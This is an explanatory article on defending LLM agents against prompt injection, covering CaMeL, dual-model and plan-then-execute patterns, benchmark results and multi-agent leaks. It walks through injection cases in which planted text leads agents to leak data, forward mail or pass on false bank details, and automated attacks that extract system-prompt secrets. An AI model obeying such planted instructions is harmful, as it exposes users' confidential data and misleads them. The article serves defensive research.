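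Software can also ask the user to confirm before it sends, deletes or pays for anything. This works only if the user reads the request, and people who see too many requests start to approve them automatically. Exempting emails to colleagues would reduce the number of requests, but an attacker could then have the assistant email a colleague and ask them to approve something dangerous. Even a careful user can miss stolen data hidden in invisible characters.

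An assistant can also leak data without using a tool, by putting it in a web address in its answer, as in EchoLeak. An application can prevent this by not loading external images and by removing links to unapproved sites, though EchoLeak got past such safeguards.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues also describe six designs that restrict what untrusted text can influence:

| Pattern | Restriction | What planted text can still affect |
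|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model chooses from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Nothing, unless the user pastes it into the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of actions before it reads untrusted text | The details of those actions, such as the body of an email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and gives a restricted answer, such as yes or no | The answer about that document |
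| Dual model | One model plans and uses tools, while another reads untrusted text and has no tools | The text or values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The model writes a program in advance, and ordinary software runs it | The values that the program handles |
| Context minimisation | Software removes the user's request before the model writes its reply | Earlier steps, such as the search query |

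All six make the assistant less flexible. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think this is unavoidable, and that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable guarantees with current kinds of model.

### CaMeL, step by step

Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich developed the code-then-execute pattern into a full system called CaMeL, which they published in 2025. It builds on a dual-model design that Simon Willison had proposed two years earlier. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains it with a user who wants the assistant to find Bob's address in the latest email and send him a reminder about a meeting:

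1. A planning model receives the user's request but not the email. It writes a short program that fetches the email, finds Bob's address in it and sends the reminder.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. The planning model never sees what the email contains.
3. A second, quarantined model reads the email and returns an address. It has no tools, so an instruction in the email might make it return the wrong address but can't add a step to the program.
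4. The interpreter labels each piece of data with its source and with who may read it. The address came from the email, so it gets the email's untrusted label.
5. Before each action, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. If the policy allows email only to trusted recipients and this address isn't one, the interpreter asks the user to approve the message.

If L(x) is the set of sources behind a piece of data x, the rule in the fourth step is roughly

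L(y) = L(x₁) ∪ … ∪ L(xₙ)

for any y that the program computes from x₁ to xₙ. A value therefore can't lose its untrusted label by passing through several steps.

Willison's original design lacked these labels, so a hostile message could have replaced Bob's address with the attacker's, and the assistant would have sent the email there while still following its plan. Labels can also protect confidential data. For example, a policy can block an email that contains private text if the recipient has no right to read it.

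The guarantee has gaps. Untrusted text can still influence which branch of a program runs. Debenedetti and colleagues also showed that information can leak indirectly, for instance when an attacker causes an error that depends on private data. Someone also has to write and update the policies. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) notes that enforcing a policy doesn't establish that it captures what the user wanted.

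### The cost in completed tasks

*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of tasks on the AgentDojo benchmark with CaMeL and 84% without it. None of the injection attacks that CaMeL's design covers succeeded, but CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens.

A loss of seven points is probably too optimistic for many real jobs. Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, found that only six of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan after it sees new information. They built 60 tasks that all do. In each one, the agent also has to follow a helpful instruction that it finds along the way, such as a checkout page that tells it to log in first. These are some of their results for GPT-4o:

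| Defence | Tasks completed without an attack | Attack success |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Sandwiching | 63.3% | 31.2% |
| PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Progent | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| CaMeL | 0.0% | 0.0% |

Progent checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes and updates. DRIFT, which some of the same researchers designed, makes a plan in advance but can approve changes to it.

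CaMeL's perfect security score means little here, since it completed no tasks. But Li and colleagues chose only tasks of the kind that CaMeL handles worst, so 0% is no estimate of its performance in ordinary use. If a share f of a company's tasks needs a new plan midway, and CaMeL completes a share c of the others and none of these, it completes

(1 − f) × c

of all tasks. On AgentDojo, f is 6/97, so a total of 77% implies that c is about 82%. With the same c, a company whose tasks needed a new plan half the time would see about 41% completed. The formula is crude, but f is something that a company could estimate from its own records before choosing a design.

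Stronger models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, October 2026) tested CaMeL with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of tasks about industrial equipment. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. Most of the failures happened because the model committed to a plan before seeing the data. CaMeL's data policies were switched off in these tests, so the results don't include the effect of blocked actions or requests for approval.

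How developers implement the idea also matters. *INFUSE* (2026) tested a version of Progent and a simplified CaMeL-style gate that checks an agent's commands against a policy derived from the user's request. Neither clearly reduced attack success. The paper limits this conclusion to its own adaptations, but the result is a reason to be wary of products that use part of CaMeL's design and advertise its guarantee.

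Few researchers have tested these systems with adaptive attacks, which defeated many trained defences and detectors. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds agent security tools, ran a small test of this kind on Progent, targeting its weakest point, the language model that updates the rules. With Qwen2.5-7B as the agent, the standard attack succeeded 25.8% of the time without Progent and 4.2% with it, while the attack adapted to Progent succeeded 2.6% of the time. The adapted attack may have been a poor one, since it did worse than the standard attack. Progent also reduced the share of tasks that the agent completed under attack from 45.2% to 27.1%, and needed about 15 times as many model calls.

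### When one agent instructs another

CaMeL's guarantee applies to one agent at a time, and it can fail when protected agents work together. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system in which one agent read a database of job applicants, a second coordinated the work and a third sent messages. The user asked the system to send a summary to a colleague. Someone had planted an instruction in the database, and it passed into the summary as harmless data. The coordinating agent put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, which treated the whole request as coming from its user and sent the applicants' details to an outside address as well as to the colleague.

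The messaging agent had no way to determine where the text came from. Chang and colleagues suspected that the same was true in their team of GPT-4o agents.

Peters-Gill and colleagues repaired the fault by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter keeps anything that came from a tool out of the instruction channel. They then ran 949 fixed attacks on each of the five models. On average, 12.9% succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent separately, and none with the two channels. The repair lowered task completion on AssetOpsBench by another 3.2 points. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack even without CaMeL, so these attacks were too weak to measure how much protection the design adds for the best current models.

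### Searching answers for known secrets

Ordinary code can also check what a model writes before anyone sees it. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, Deep, Emmons and colleagues (April 2026) put three secrets, including a database access code, into Gemini 2.5 Pro's system prompt. They switched off the model's built-in safety filters and had an automated attacker try to extract the secrets. The attacker made ten attempts per round for up to 500 rounds, learning from each round.

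They compared nine configurations, including one with no defence. The five single defences other than output filtering all looked fairly strong after 25 rounds, but all of them later gave way to a serious leak:

| Defence | Round of the first serious leak |
|---|---|
| Screening the user's input | 39 |
| Security rules in the prompt | 49 |
| Marking the user's input as data | 84 |
| Ranking instructions by priority | 247 |
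| Security rules before and after the input | 277 |
| Output filter | none in 500 |
| All of the above together | none in 500 |

The output filter blocked any answer that contained text from the system prompt. In repeated runs of the two configurations that included it, Deep and colleagues report no leaks in 15,000 attacks, although the six runs of 5,000 attacks they describe would total 30,000. When they removed the filter from the combined defence, 23 of 5,000 attacks produced minor leaks.

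The perfect score is weaker evidence than it seems because the scoring program, like the filter, looked for exact text from the system prompt. The researchers acknowledge that both could have missed a secret the model paraphrased or encoded. They didn't measure how many legitimate answers the filter blocked, and most of them work for a company that sells this kind of testing. The attacks also came from the user in single messages, not from retrieved documents.

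Still, an exact-match filter takes little compute, and no argument can stop it from blocking an exact copy of a password on its list. It works because someone can list every secret in advance, which is impossible for all the false, misleading or harmful things a model might write in an open-ended answer. A program could check the number of leave days in the handbook assistant's reply only if someone had already given it the right number. A better solution for passwords and access codes is to keep them out of the model's context, as Deep and colleagues also recommend.

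### A hostile message in the mailbox

Suppose an employee asks an assistant to summarise the morning's 20 emails. One is from an outsider and contains hidden instructions to forward confidential messages to an outside address and to report that a supplier has changed its bank details. Suppose also that the model reading the message is completely taken in. The restrictions then have these effects:

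| Restriction | What it prevents | What the attacker can still try |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant has only the employee's access rights | Taking messages from a colleague's mailbox | Taking the employee's own confidential messages |
| The assistant can read email but not send it during this task | Forwarding messages | Leaking text through a link or image in the summary |
| The application loads no outside images and removes links | Leaking text through a web address | Persuading the employee to phone a number or visit a site |
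| Code searches the summary for known secrets | Displaying a listed password | Displaying anything unlisted or reworded |
| A separate model summarises each email, and code adds the real sender's name | Changing the summaries of the other 19 emails | Lying in the summary of its own email |

If the employee's request did involve sending something, asking the employee to confirm it would add another check, provided they looked closely at the recipient and the text.

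CaMeL would turn the request into a program that fetches the emails, has the quarantined model summarise them and displays the result. No step sends anything, so the instruction to forward messages fails however convincing it is. But the summary can still include the false bank details, and the employee may then pay the attacker, even though the software only displayed a summary as asked. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the same weakness in their email example, where the quarantined model can still return text that the attacker controls.

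The last restriction in the table reduces this danger. Each model reads only one email, so it cannot leak or distort the other 19, and the claim about the bank details appears under the outsider's name. The employee can then doubt the claim about as easily as if they had opened the email themselves. In a combined summary, the same claim could appear among true statements with no sign of who made it. However, separate summaries are less useful when the employee wants to know how several emails fit together.

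### The failures that remain

These designs mainly address injected instructions, and only when the attacker is trying to trigger an action. A poisoned document that gives the wrong number of leave days can mislead an employee without triggering any forbidden action, so the false figure can pass through CaMeL unchanged. According to Narisetty and colleagues, CaMeL's designers explicitly exclude misleading summaries from its aims. *Kairos* (2026) describes a monitor for everything an agent sends out of its environment, and it also excludes harm done by the text of the answer alone. To protect against false claims, a company still depends on controlling who can edit the documents, and on methods such as voting across passages when there are enough passages that have not been poisoned.

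These designs also do little about harmful requests from the user, because they treat the user's request as the one thing to trust. Access rights limit what a malicious employee can make an assistant do, but not the advice it can write. If the employee asks how to get invented expenses past the finance department, CaMeL can plan a search of the handbook and pass the results to the quarantined model as it would any others. CaMeL might make refusal slightly more likely, though it was not designed to, because its planning model reads the request before any documents arrive, much as in a plain chat, where models refuse more often. The evaluations of CaMeL described here did not test this, because they measured injections and completed tasks.
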